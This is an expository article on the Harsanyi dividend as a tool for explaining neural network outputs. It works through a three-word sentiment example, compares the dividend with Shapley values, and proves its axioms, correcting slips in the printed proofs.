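# The axioms of the Harsanyi dividend and what they show about explanations of neural networks

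## What is a Harsanyi dividend, and what does it measure in a neural network?

The Harsanyi dividend of a group of players is a number that measures what the group gains by acting together, beyond what its smaller subgroups already account for. It comes from cooperative game theory, where the economist John Harsanyi introduced it in 1959 as a tool for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Since 2021 researchers have also used it to explain the outputs of neural networks. In this use, the players are the words of a sentence or the regions of an image, and the dividend of a set of words measures what that set adds to the network's output beyond what its smaller subsets add.

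Researchers who use the Harsanyi dividend to explain neural networks prove that it satisfies a list of mathematical properties, which they call axioms, and offer the list as a reason to trust the explanations. Judging that argument requires knowing what the dividend computes and what it is computed from.

### From a network and an input to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players, N, and a function v that assigns a number, called a payoff, to every subset of N. The players don't have to be people or want anything.

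A trained network and one input are enough to supply those numbers. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021; a DNN is a deep neural network, one with many layers) uses the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The sentence has six words, so the game has six players, called input variables. For any subset S of the words, the researcher keeps the words in S, masks the others, runs the network and records the output as v(S). Six words have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, so the game is a table of 64 outputs. These include v(N), the output on the intact sentence, and v(∅), the output when every word is masked.

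Most networks take an input of fixed shape, so masking a variable usually means replacing it with a baseline value that represents its absence. If variable i has the value x_i in the original input and the baseline value r_i, the masked input for S has x_i in every position that belongs to S and r_i everywhere else. Changing the baseline changes the game and its dividends, and a sensible choice depends on the data. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, used the average of each variable over all samples for tabular data and photographs, zero for the pixels of handwritten digits, and the centre of the whole cloud for three-dimensional point clouds.

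The output also has to be a single number, but a classifier produces a probability for each class. Ren and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. The log-odds is zero when p = 1/2 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The number of network runs needed doubles with each added variable, so researchers choose fairly coarse units. An object in the point-cloud dataset that Li and Zhang used typically has 2,500 points, which they grouped into eight to ten parts, such as the front wheel and the seat of a motorbike. Ten parts require 1,024 runs. Sixteen variables require 65,536, and this is the largest size for which *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software package for computing measures such as the Harsanyi dividend, stores the output for every subset of variables.

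### A three-word example

Suppose a network scores the sentiment of the phrase "not very good", with higher numbers for more positive text. The words are numbered in order, so 1 is "not", 2 is "very" and 3 is "good". v(13) is the output when the network receives "not" and "good" with "very" masked, and the other outputs are written the same way. The outputs in the table are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The last column lists the Harsanyi dividends, I(S).

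| Words kept | S | v(S) | I(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ∅ | 1 | 1 |
| not | {1} | −1 | −2 |
| very | {2} | 1 | 0 |
| good | {3} | 5 | 4 |
| not, very | {1, 2} | −1 | 0 |
| not, good | {1, 3} | −3 | −6 |
| very, good | {2, 3} | 7 | 2 |
| not, very, good | {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 1 |

The outputs are roughly what an English speaker would expect. "Good" scores 5 and "very good" scores 7. "Not good" scores −3, and "not very good", which is milder, scores 0. When every word is masked, the network still gives a slightly positive score of 1.

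That last entry breaks a standard convention. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) requires a cooperative game to have v(∅) = 0, since a coalition with no members earns nothing. But a network still outputs something when its input is fully masked. The mismatch is harmless, because subtracting v(∅) from all eight outputs restores the convention and changes only the empty set's dividend, which drops from 1 to 0.

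### The definition, one variable at a time

The dividend of the empty set is just the output with everything masked: I(∅) = v(∅) = 1.

For a single variable, the dividend is the change in output when that variable alone comes back:

I(3) = v(3) − v(∅) = 5 − 1 = 4.

For a pair, the question is how far the output differs from what the two separate changes would predict. Start from the masked output of 1, add −2 for "not" and 4 for "good", and the prediction for "not good" is 3. The actual output is −3. The gap of −6 is the dividend of the pair:

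I(13) = v(13) − v(1) − v(3) + v(∅) = −3 + 1 − 5 + 1 = −6.

The term v(∅), the masked output, is added back because v(1) and v(3) each include it, so subtracting both removes it one time too many.

For three variables the same bookkeeping runs one step further:

I(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅)

= 0 + 1 + 3 − 7 − 1 + 1 + 5 − 1 = 1.

In general, for any set S,

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

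where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of variables in S. Subsets that lack an even number of members of S enter with a plus sign and those that lack an odd number enter with a minus sign. There is a less forbidding way to get the same number. Work upwards from the small sets, and for each S subtract from v(S) the dividends of all its smaller subsets. For the full phrase those smaller dividends are 1, −2, 0, 4, 0, −6 and 2. They add up to −1, the output is 0, and the remainder is 1.

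A game on n variables has 2ⁿ dividends, one for each subset. The order of a dividend is the number of variables in its set, so I(13) has order two.

### Why researchers read it as an AND

Ren and colleagues describe each set of variables as an AND relationship. In their example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and this meaning affects the network's output only when all three words are present. Masking any one of them removes the effect. Li and Zhang give the examples of "green" and "hand", which together mean a beginner, and of the eyes, nose and mouth, which together make a face.

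One can make the reading exact by writing the whole game as a formula. Let x₁ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is masked, and likewise x₂ and x₃ for the other two words. Then every output in the table comes from

v = 1 − 2x₁ + 4x₃ − 6x₁x₃ + 2x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃.

The coefficients are the dividends. A product such as x₁x₃ equals 1 only when both words are present, so the sum includes the −6 only when the input contains both "not" and "good". Ren and colleagues draw this sum as a graph, with the words at the bottom, one node for each combination above them, and the network's output at the top.

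We can also use the formula to calculate how masking a word in the full phrase changes the output. Setting x₁ to 0 removes every term that contains x₁. Those terms add up to −2 − 6 + 1 = −7, so the output should rise from 0 to 7, which matches the score for "very good".

Some of the language used for this reading is stronger than the mathematics supports. Ren and colleagues call the dividends "causal effects", but they clarify that they mean the mathematical dependence of the network's output on its input, not causation in the world the data describe. They also write that input variables interact to form concepts rather than contributing individually. Taken literally, that is too strong, because single variables have dividends too. In the example, the largest positive dividend belongs to "good" by itself.

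A negative dividend can arise because two words are redundant or because one reverses the effect of the other. Muschalik and colleagues read a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. For an example of redundancy, suppose that an output is 1 whenever at least one of two synonyms is present and 0 otherwise. Each synonym then has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second synonym adds nothing new. In "not good", the dividend is negative because "not" reverses the effect of "good". A negative dividend shows only that the pair's combined effect is less than the sum of the two words' separate effects, so one has to look at the outputs to find out why.

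A zero can mislead in a similar way, because the network may still use a word whose own dividend is 0. "Very" has a dividend of 0 on its own and 0 with "not", but it raises the output for "good" from 5 to 7 and for "not good" from −3 to 0. All of its influence appears in the dividends of the two sets that contain both "very" and "good".

A dividend is specific to one network and one input. Ren and colleagues point out that the pixels that form the head in a picture of a cat may have a large dividend, while pixels in the same positions in a picture of a bus form nothing in particular and may have a dividend near zero.

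### What a score for each word leaves out

Three words give eight numbers, but most users of explanation methods want a single score per word. The Shapley value is the best-known way to get one. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. It is based on the marginal contribution, v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T), which is the change in output when variable i is added to the set T of variables already present. This change usually depends on the context, meaning which other variables are present. The Shapley value of a variable is its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the variables could be added one by one.

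Three words allow six orders:

| Order of adding | "not" | "very" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| not, good, very | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| very, not, good | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| very, good, not | −7 | 0 | 6 |
| good, not, very | −8 | 3 | 4 |
| good, very, not | −7 | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | **−14/3** | **4/3** | **7/3** |

For larger games, listing the orders is hopeless, and one groups them by the set T of variables that come before i:

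φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ),

where the sum runs over all sets T that do not contain i. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of T precede i. With three variables it is 1/3 when T is empty, 1/6 when T has one member and 1/3 when T has two. For "good" this gives 4/3 − 1/3 + 1 + 1/3 = 7/3, as in the table.

The three scores add up to −1, which is the difference between the output on the full phrase (0) and the output with everything masked (1). They are a reasonable summary, since "not" lowers the output a lot and the other two words raise it a little. But the column for "good" shows that the word contributes 4 when it comes first, 6 when it joins "very", and −2 when it joins "not". The combination of "not" and "good" has a dividend of −6, the largest in the table in absolute value. You can't see any of this from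 the score of 7/3 for "good", which suggests a mildly positive word.

A second network shows how much information the Shapley values lose. It adds a fixed score for each word to a starting value of 1: −14/3 for "not", 4/3 for "very" and 7/3 for "good". Its output on the full phrase is also 0, and its Shapley values are the same as the first network's. But in this network "good" raises the output by 7/3 in every context, even after "not". The Shapley values alone therefore can't distinguish the two networks, although only the first handles negation. The dividends can, because every dividend of order two or three is zero in the additive network.

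Muschalik and colleagues make the same criticism using the example of latitude and longitude. Each coordinate gives some information about a house, but only the two together fix its location, and a separate score for each cannot show that. The averages and the dividends are still closely related, because splitting every dividend equally among the members of its set gives the Shapley values. For "good", the Shapley value is 4 − 3 + 1 + 1/3 = 7/3.

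### Where the dividend came from

Lloyd Shapley used these numbers before they were called Harsanyi dividends. In 1953, he introduced his value and proved that only one rule meets a short list of conditions (the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives three). His proof relies on unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a set T, a coalition earns 1 if it includes every member of T and 0 otherwise. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and the weights are the Harsanyi dividends. Once Shapley's conditions had fixed the value for unanimity games, they fixed it for all games. The formula for "not very good" above is such a sum, where each product of x's acts as a unanimity game and the 1 at the front is the fully masked output.

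According to *On Harsanyi dividends and asymmetric values* (Dehez, 2017), Harsanyi introduced the dividend in 1959 by taking Shapley's decomposition and treating each weight as an amount that a coalition distributes among its members. A player receives a share from every coalition they belong to. Harsanyi was interested in bargaining, including games in which players cannot freely transfer payoff to one another, and he returned to the subject in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). Papers on neural networks tend to cite the 1963 article as the origin of the dividend.

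Möbius inversion is a method from number theory for recovering individual terms from their running totals. In 1964 the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota published a general theory of it, which includes the formula for I(S) as a special case where the outputs v(S) are the running totals and the dividends are the terms. This is why Muschalik and colleagues call the dividend the Möbius interaction or Möbius transform.

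Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University extended the Harsanyi dividend to neural networks. Li and Zhang credit Ren and colleagues with proposing it as a measure for the concepts that a network encodes. The group's *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes the dividend as the extra benefit of variables working together, compared with working alone or in smaller patterns. The formula has stayed the same under different names and symbols. Ren and colleagues write w_S, while *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) and *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) use the term "AND interaction".

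### What "axiom" means here

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* calls the dividend "a trustworthy metric for the interaction utility" because it satisfies seven axioms: efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry, anonymity, recursive, and interaction distribution. Ren and colleagues list the same seven axioms and draw the same conclusion.

In this literature, an axiom is a property that someone demands of a measure and which the measure may lack, rather than a self-evident truth, as in everyday English, or an unproved starting point, as in geometry. We can prove from the formula for I(S) that the dividend satisfies the seven axioms, but the proof doesn't show that these are the right properties to demand of an explanation.

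Gevaert and Saeys show where such demands come from. They take a game with three players whose full coalition earns 8, and score each player by the average payoff of the coalitions that include that player. The scores are 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to 15.25, so they can't be used to divide 8. Player 1 also scores 4.25 despite adding only 1 to every coalition. If every coalition with player 2 earned 3 more, player 1's score would rise to 5.75, even though player 1 still added only 1. People who want a fair division will object to both results, and each objection, stated precisely, becomes an axiom. The scores must add up to the full coalition's payoff, and a player who adds the same amount to every coalition must score that amount.

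Some purposes don't require scores that add up to the total. The Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition of the other players, doesn't guarantee this, but it is a standard index of voting power. In a vote, it gives the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome, and those probabilities don't need to sum to a fixed total.

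## What do efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry require, and how are they proved?

The Shapley value, which gives each variable one score, satisfies four conditions called efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry. The Harsanyi dividend gives a number to every set of variables, so Ren and colleagues restate the conditions for sets. They also include anonymity, which is closely related to symmetry. The proofs are short, and several depend on the same cancellation.

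### The cancellation

The cancellation concerns only the plus and minus signs in the formula for I(S). With three words, one subset lacks nothing, three lack one word, three lack two, and one lacks all three. The signs add up to 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0. The same happens for every set except the empty one:

Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) = 0 if S has any members, and 1 if S is empty,

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S.

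Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove this as a lemma in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, a retitled version of the paper on masked states. If C(s, t) is the number of subsets of size t in a set with s members, the sum is Σ C(s, t)(−1)^(s−t), which equals (1 − 1)^s by the binomial theorem. This is 0 for s ≥ 1 and 1 for s = 0.

Pairing subsets also proves this without the binomial theorem. If S has a member i, each subset without i pairs with the same subset plus i. Their terms have opposite signs, so they cancel. If S is empty, its only subset has no partner, so its term does not cancel.

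### Efficiency

Efficiency is the equation

Σ I(S) = v(N), summed over all subsets S of N.

The numbers in the explanation must account for the output on the intact input, with nothing left over.

To prove it, write out every dividend as its signed sum of outputs and count how often a particular output v(T) appears in the grand total. It appears once in I(S) for each S that contains T, with the sign (−1)^(|S|−|T|). Such an S consists of T plus some number m of the other n − |T| variables, and there are C(n − |T|, m) ways to choose those. The coefficient of v(T) is therefore

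Σ C(n − |T|, m)(−1)^m = (1 − 1)^(n−|T|), summed over m from 0 to n − |T|.

This is 0 as long as at least one variable lies outside T. Only T = N is left, with a coefficient of 1.

In "not very good" the eight dividends are 1, −2, 0, 4, 0, −6, 2 and 1. They add up to 0, which is the output on the full phrase. The output for "good" alone, v(3) = 5, appears in I(3) and I(123) with a plus sign and in I(13) and I(23) with a minus sign, so it cancels in the sum. The output on the full phrase appears only in I(123), so nothing cancels it.

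Ren and colleagues include the empty set in the sum, while Ren, Zhou and colleagues write the masked output v(∅) separately and sum over the non-empty sets. The two equations are equivalent because I(∅) = v(∅). In the example, the dividends of the seven non-empty sets add up to −1, the change in output from the fully masked phrase to the intact one.

Efficiency is a single equation in 2ⁿ numbers, so by itself it excludes very little. For example, a rule that assigns v(N) to the full set and 0 to every other set satisfies efficiency for any network. For "not very good", where the output is 0, this rule's explanation assigns 0 to all eight sets.

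### Reconstruction

Nothing in the count above depends on N being the full set. Fix any set S and add up the dividends of its subsets only. The output v(L) now has the coefficient (1 − 1)^(|S|−|L|), which vanishes unless L = S. So

Σ I(T) = v(S), summed over all subsets T of S,

and this holds for every S. Efficiency is the case S = N. The other 2ⁿ − 1 equations concern masked inputs, and they make reconstruction a far stronger property. For "not good", the dividends inside the set are 1, −2, 4 and −6, which add up to the output of −3. For "very good" they are 1, 0, 4 and 2, which add up to 7. The rule that produced eight zeros fails here, because its numbers give 0 for "good" on its own, where the network's output is 5.

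Ren and colleagues call this property faithfulness and prove it as a theorem separate from the seven axioms. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) call it universal matching in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, where they look for conditions under which most of a network's dividends are close to zero.

An example of this property comes from *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023), which studies KataGo, a Go program that has beaten top human players. The paper uses the part of KataGo that estimates White's chance of winning from the stones on the board. The input variables are ten stones, masking a stone means removing it from the board, and the output is the log-odds that White wins. Each of the ten stones can be kept or removed, which gives 1,024 positions. If one keeps all 1,024 dividends, they reproduce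 the network's score for each position exactly.

Scores for single variables can satisfy efficiency without satisfying reconstruction. The Shapley values for "not very good" and the masked output of 1 add up to the phrase's output of 0. But adding only the scores for "not" and "good" to the masked output gives 1 − 14/3 + 7/3 = −4/3, while the network's output for "not good" is −3. New Shapley values computed for the two-word phrase would add up correctly, but they would be different (−5 for "not" and 1 for "good"). A dividend I(S) uses only outputs for subsets of S, so it stays the same whether or not the phrase's other words are masked. Ren and colleagues write more generally that earlier explanation methods cannot mimic a network's outputs on masked inputs.

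They also point out, correctly, that the result holds whether or not the input variables depend on one another. The proof works for any table of 2ⁿ numbers, even random ones, so the result describes the formula for I(S) and gives no information about the network that produced the outputs.

Gevaert and Saeys state the underlying fact in general form as the inclusion-exclusion principle. For any two functions f and g defined on the subsets of a finite set, g(A) is the sum of f(B) over all subsets B of A if and only if f(A) is the signed sum of g(B) over the same subsets. If f gives the dividends and g the outputs, one direction means that the dividends reconstruct the outputs, and the other means that no other numbers do.

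### Linearity

Suppose that the outputs of one model are the sums of the outputs of two others, so that v(S) = t(S) + u(S) for every S. Linearity requires that the dividends add up in the same way:

I_v(S) = I_t(S) + I_u(S) for every S.

If someone combines two models by adding their outputs, the explanation of the combination should be the sum of the two explanations.

Linearity follows from the formula for I(S), because its signs depend only on the sizes of the sets, not on the outputs. Replacing each v(T) with t(T) + u(T) and splitting the sum in two gives I_t(S) + I_u(S). The same proof works if the outputs are multiplied by constants, so the dividend of a weighted average of models is the weighted average of their dividends. The papers state linearity only for a plain sum.

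The result is correct, but the printed proof has a slip. Ren and colleagues sum over subsets S′ of S, but write the output for S in each term instead of the output for S′. Taken literally, the output would be the same in every term, the terms would cancel, and every non-empty set would have a dividend of 0. Ren, Zhou and colleagues make the same slip in the middle line of their proof and use the right subsets in the next line.

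Averaging two networks is a simple way to see linearity at work. Take the network from the running example and a second network that ignores combinations. The second network starts from 1, adds −2 for "not", nothing for "very" and 4 for "good". The two networks agree on the fully masked phrase, on each single word and on "not very". They differ on the remaining three sets:

| Words kept | v, first network | v, second network | v, average | I, first network | I, second network | I, average |
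|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | −3 | 3 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −3 |
| very, good | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| not, very, good | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Computing the dividend of "not good" directly from the averaged outputs gives 0 + 1 − 5 + 1 = −3, the average of −6 and 0. The averaged model's dividend is half of −6 because only one of the two networks handles the negation.

Linearity applies to whatever number the researcher records as the output, and an ensemble's recorded output may not be the average of its members' recorded outputs. If two classifiers assign the correct class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, their log-odds are 0 and about 2.2, with a mean of 1.1. The average probability is 0.7, and its log-odds are about 0.85. A researcher who averages the probabilities but records log-odds therefore can't obtain the ensemble's dividends by averaging its members' dividends.

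Because the dividend is linear, noise in the outputs also carries into the explanation. If each recorded output is a clean value plus an error, the dividend is the clean dividend plus the dividend of the errors. Zhou and colleagues show that when the errors are independent, the variance of I(S) is the sum of the variances of the 2^|S| outputs that enter it. If every output has the same variance, a dividend of order ten has 1,024 times that variance, or 32 times the standard deviation. The formula adds and subtracts outputs at full weight, so the errors don't shrink through averaging.

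Linearity also helps prove that subtracting v(∅) from every output changes only the empty set's dividend, which is useful for the next axiom. Adding a constant c to every output is the same as adding a model whose output is always c. By the cancellation, that model has a dividend of c for the empty set and 0 for every other set.

### Dummy

Some variables add the same amount to the output whichever other variables are present. In the second network above, "not" always lowers the output by 2. An explanation that listed interactions between such a variable and others would be misleading, so the dummy axiom excludes these interactions.

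For the proof, we need the dividend of a set that contains i, written S ∪ {i} with i outside S. Its subsets come in pairs: each subset L of S, and the same L with i added. The two outputs in a pair enter the dividend with opposite signs. Grouping them gives

I(S ∪ {i}) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) [ v(L ∪ {i}) − v(L) ], summed over all subsets L of S.

The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of i in the context L. If i adds the same amount d in every context, we can take d out of the sum, leaving the alternating sum of signs, which is 0 when S has any members and 1 when S is empty. So every set that joins i to other variables has a dividend of 0, and the dividend of i alone is d.

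We can check the grouping with the word "very" in the original network. It adds 0 to the masked phrase, 0 to "not", 2 to "good" and 3 to "not good". These amounts differ, so "very" isn't a dummy variable. For the full phrase, the formula takes the contribution of "very" to "not good", subtracts its contributions to "not" and "good", and adds back its contribution to the masked phrase. This gives 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 1, which matches I(123).

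The converse of the axiom also holds, although the papers don't list it. Ren and colleagues prove that the marginal contribution of i in a context S equals the sum of the dividends I(L ∪ {i}) over all subsets L of S. If all of these dividends except I(i) are 0, the contribution is I(i) in every context. A variable is therefore a dummy exactly when it has no interactions.

The axiom applies only if i contributes exactly the same amount in all 2^(n−1) contexts, which is 32 for a six-word sentence, and a trained network will rarely meet this condition. The formula also shows that if the contribution of i stays within ε of a constant, the dividend of S ∪ {i} can be as large as 2^|S| · ε. If S has nine variables and ε = 0.01, the dividend can reach about 5, even though i is almost a dummy.

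### Two repairs to the printed dummy axiom

Ren and colleagues define a dummy variable by the condition

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + v(i) for every S without i,

and conclude that I(S ∪ {i}) = 0 for every S without i. Both halves need a correction.

The trouble with the condition appears when S is empty. It then says v(i) = v(∅) + v(i), which forces v(∅) to be 0. A network whose fully masked output is anything else can't have a dummy variable under this definition, however simply it treats its inputs. The second network above has a masked output of 1. "Not" adds −2 in every context, so it ought to qualify. But its output for "not good" is 3, while v(3) + v(1) = 5 − 1 = 4. The sum is too large by 1, because both v(3) and v(1) contain the masked output. The condition that works for all networks is

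v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = v(i) − v(∅) for every S without i.

For "not" and "good" this reads 3 − 5 = −1 − 1, and both sides are −2.

The conclusion also fails when S is empty, where it becomes I(i) = 0. A counterexample is the game v(S) = |S|, whose output is the number of variables present. The output is 0 when all variables are masked, and each variable adds 1 in every context, so every variable meets even the printed condition. But the dividend of each single variable is 1 − 0 = 1. The last step of the printed proof replaces an alternating sum over the subsets of S with 0, which is valid only if S is non-empty, so the conclusion should cover only non-empty S. Ren and colleagues state this correctly in words, describing a dummy variable as having no effect "with other variables".

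Other papers from the same research group make one or both of the repairs, or use a different axiom under the same name. Ren, Zhou and colleagues restrict the conclusion to non-empty S but keep the old condition. Their statement of efficiency writes v(∅) separately, which allows for a masked output other than 0, so the two axioms don't fit together well. Zhou and colleagues have the same combination. The mismatch has practical consequences in their setting, because the "fully masked" board still holds all the stones that the researchers left out of the analysis. The network's score for that board is 0 only if it gives White exactly an even chance.

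Ren, Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by defining u(S) = v(S) − v(∅) and computing the dividends from u. Then u(∅) = 0, and every dividend except the empty set's stays the same. Their condition u(S ∪ {i}) = u(S) + u(i) has the same form as the old one, but it becomes the corrected condition above when written in terms of v. Their conclusion also excludes the empty set, so their version is correct as printed.

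In *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use a method derived from the dividend to split the internal features of image-generating networks into parts. They also use u, but their dummy condition is u(S ∪ {i}) = u(S), which describes a null variable, one that never changes the output. This version is true but covers much less. It doesn't apply to "not" in the second network, because "not" lowers every output by 2.

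| Paper | Condition, for every S without i | Claim that I(S ∪ {i}) = 0 covers | Still to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + v(i) | every S | condition and conclusion |
| Ren, Zhou and colleagues | v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + v(i) | non-empty S | condition |
| Zhou and colleagues | v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + v(i) | non-empty S | condition |
| Ren, Gao and colleagues | u(S ∪ {i}) = u(S) + u(i) | non-empty S | nothing |
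| Chen and colleagues | u(S ∪ {i}) = u(S) | non-empty S | nothing, but null variables only |

The conclusion stated by Ren and colleagues would fit the condition that Chen and colleagues give. A null variable adds d = 0 whichever other variables are present, so every dividend that involves it is 0, including its own.

When Ren, Zhou and colleagues list the axioms of the Shapley value, they keep the standard distinction between a dummy player, which receives what it earns alone, and a null player, which receives nothing. For dividends, the dummy axiom as usually stated specifies only the dummy variable's interactions with other variables, not its own dividend. That dividend is I(i) = v(i) − v(∅) by the definition of a dividend of order one.

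None of these slips affects a computed dividend, but they matter to someone who uses the axiom to test an implementation, for instance on a network built with a known dummy variable. With the uncorrected condition, the axiom could appear not to apply to that network, and with the uncorrected conclusion, a correct program could appear to fail.

### Symmetry

Two variables i and j are interchangeable if swapping one for the other never changes the output. Formally, v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither of them. Symmetry then requires that

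I(S ∪ {i}) = I(S ∪ {j}) for the same sets S.

An explanation shouldn't treat two variables differently if the network doesn't.

The proof reuses the grouping from the dummy axiom. I(S ∪ {i}) is a signed sum of the differences v(L ∪ {i}) − v(L), where L runs over the subsets of S. Since S contains neither i nor j, no L does either, so v(L ∪ {i}) = v(L ∪ {j}) by assumption. Replacing each v(L ∪ {i}) by v(L ∪ {j}) leaves the signs and the terms v(L) unchanged, and the sum becomes I(S ∪ {j}).

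No two words in "not very good" are interchangeable, because their separate outputs differ (−1, 1 and 5). Suppose we replace "very" with "nice", and the network outputs 5 for either "nice" or "good" alone and −3 for either word together with "not". The output with every word masked is still 1, and the output for "not" is still −1. Then "nice" and "good" each have a dividend of 5 − 1 = 4, and each has a dividend of −3 + 1 − 5 + 1 = −6 with "not". The condition doesn't involve inputs that contain both words, so they are interchangeable whether the network outputs 6 or 60 for "nice good".

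Whether two words are symmetric depends only on how the network responds to them. If the network outputs 5 for "good" and 4.9 for "nice", the axiom doesn't apply, even if a reader considers them synonyms. Two copies of the same word in one sentence may not be interchangeable either, because a network that takes word order into account may respond differently to each.

### Anonymity

Numbering the words 1, 2 and 3 was an arbitrary choice, and anonymity requires that it make no difference. Let π be a permutation of N, meaning a rule that gives each variable a new label. Write πS for the set of new labels of the members of S, and πv for the same table of outputs under the new labels, so that (πv)(πS) = v(S). Then

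I_πv(πS) = I_v(S) for every S and every π.

The proof starts from the definition of the left-hand side, a signed sum of πv over the subsets of πS. Each of those subsets is πL for exactly one subset L of S. Relabelling doesn't change the size of a set, so the term for πL has the same sign as the term for L in I_v(S). The outputs are also equal, since (πv)(πL) = v(L), so the two sums agree term by term.

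Suppose we number the words from the end, so that "good" is 1, "very" is 2 and "not" is 3. In the new table, the output for {1} is 5, so the dividend of {1} is 5 − 1 = 4, the same as when "good" was variable 3. The pair "very good" was {2, 3} and is now {1, 2}, and its dividend is still 2.

Ren and colleagues summarize the anonymity axiom as meaning that a permutation does not change the effects. The permutation relabels the inputs, so the axiom does not imply that word order is irrelevant. "Good very not" is a different input from "not very good", and a network may produce entirely different outputs for it. Gevaert and Saeys define the two ideas separately. Any function has a relabelled version, which gives the same result once the inputs carry the new labels. A *symmetric* function gives the same result when its arguments trade places. Anonymity needs only the relabelled version, which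 exists for every network, while indifference to word order would require something close to a symmetric function.

Symmetry follows from anonymity, so it adds nothing to a list that already contains the latter. Suppose that i and j are interchangeable in v, and let π swap their labels and leave all others alone. This swap doesn't change the table of outputs. A set that contains both i and j, or neither, is mapped to itself. A set that contains only i, say S ∪ {i}, is mapped to S ∪ {j}, and the two have the same output by assumption. So πv = v. Anonymity now gives

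I_v(S ∪ {i}) = I_πv(S ∪ {j}) = I_v(S ∪ {j}),

which is symmetry. The argument never uses the formula for the dividend, so it holds for any interaction index that satisfies anonymity.

The reverse is false, because a rule can satisfy symmetry and still give numbers that depend on how the variables are labelled. One such rule multiplies every dividend by the output for variable 1 alone. It satisfies symmetry because the multiplier is the same for all sets, so interchangeable variables still get equal numbers. With the original numbering, variable 1 is "not", so the multiplier is −1 and "good" gets −4. If the words are numbered from the end, variable 1 is "good", so the multiplier is 5 and "good" gets 20.

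## What do the recursive and interaction distribution axioms add?

A rule can satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry and anonymity while giving every interaction a value of 0. One such rule gives the empty set the fully masked output, each variable its Shapley value, and every larger set 0. For "not very good", the values are 1 for the empty set, −14/3, 4/3 and 7/3 for the three words, and 0 for each of the four larger sets. They add up to the phrase's output of 0, as efficiency requires, but they don't show that "not" reverses the effect of "good". The recursive and interaction distribution axioms each exclude this rule.

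### The recursive axiom

Let S be a set of variables and i a variable outside it. Ren and colleagues state the recursive axiom as

I(S ∪ {i}) = I(S | i kept) − I(S),

where I(S | i kept) is the dividend of S computed from inputs that all contain i:

I(S | i kept) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L ∪ {i}), summed over all subsets L of S.

The ordinary dividend I(S) uses only inputs with i masked, so the dividend of S ∪ {i} is the amount by which the dividend of S changes when i is unmasked.

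We can prove this by splitting the subsets of S ∪ {i} into those with i and those without, as in the proof of the dummy axiom. The terms with i add up to I(S | i kept). The terms without i have the opposite signs to those in I(S), so they add up to −I(S).

In the running example, "good" raises the output from 1 to 5 with "not" masked, and lowers it from −1 to −3 with "not" kept. The two effects are 4 and −2, and the dividend of "not good" is −2 − 4 = −6. Doing the same for every set without "not" gives the dividend of every set with it:

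| Set S | I(S), "not" masked | I(S), "not" kept | Difference | Dividend it equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | −1 | −2 | "not" |
| very | 0 | 0 | 0 | "not very" |
| good | 4 | −2 | −6 | "not good" |
| very, good | 2 | 3 | 1 | "not very good" |

The "kept" column also comes from the formula v = 1 − 2x₁ + 4x₃ − 6x₁x₃ + 2x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃. Setting x₁ to 1 combines each term that contains x₁ with the matching term that doesn't, which gives −1 − 2x₃ + 3x₂x₃.

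### Differences of differences

The recursive axiom defines "interaction" exactly, as one variable changing the effect of another. A dividend of order one is a difference between two outputs. A dividend of order two is a difference between two such differences, and each further variable requires taking another difference. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007) describe the same construction as repeated differentiation in *Bi-capacities Part I*, a paper on decision theory. Their derivative with respect to a variable is the output with that variable minus the output without it. Repeating this for every member of S gives the derivative with respect to S, and the dividend of S is this derivative's value when all variables outside S are absent.

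The differences can be taken in any order with the same result, so a single dividend has several correct descriptions. The dividend of 1 for the full phrase means that "very" weakens the negative interaction between "not" and "good" from −6 to −5. It also means that "not" strengthens the interaction between "very" and "good" from 2 to 3, and that "good" creates an interaction of 1 between "not" and "very", which otherwise have none. The dividend gives no reason to choose one description over the others, although an English speaker will prefer the one in which "very" softens the negation.

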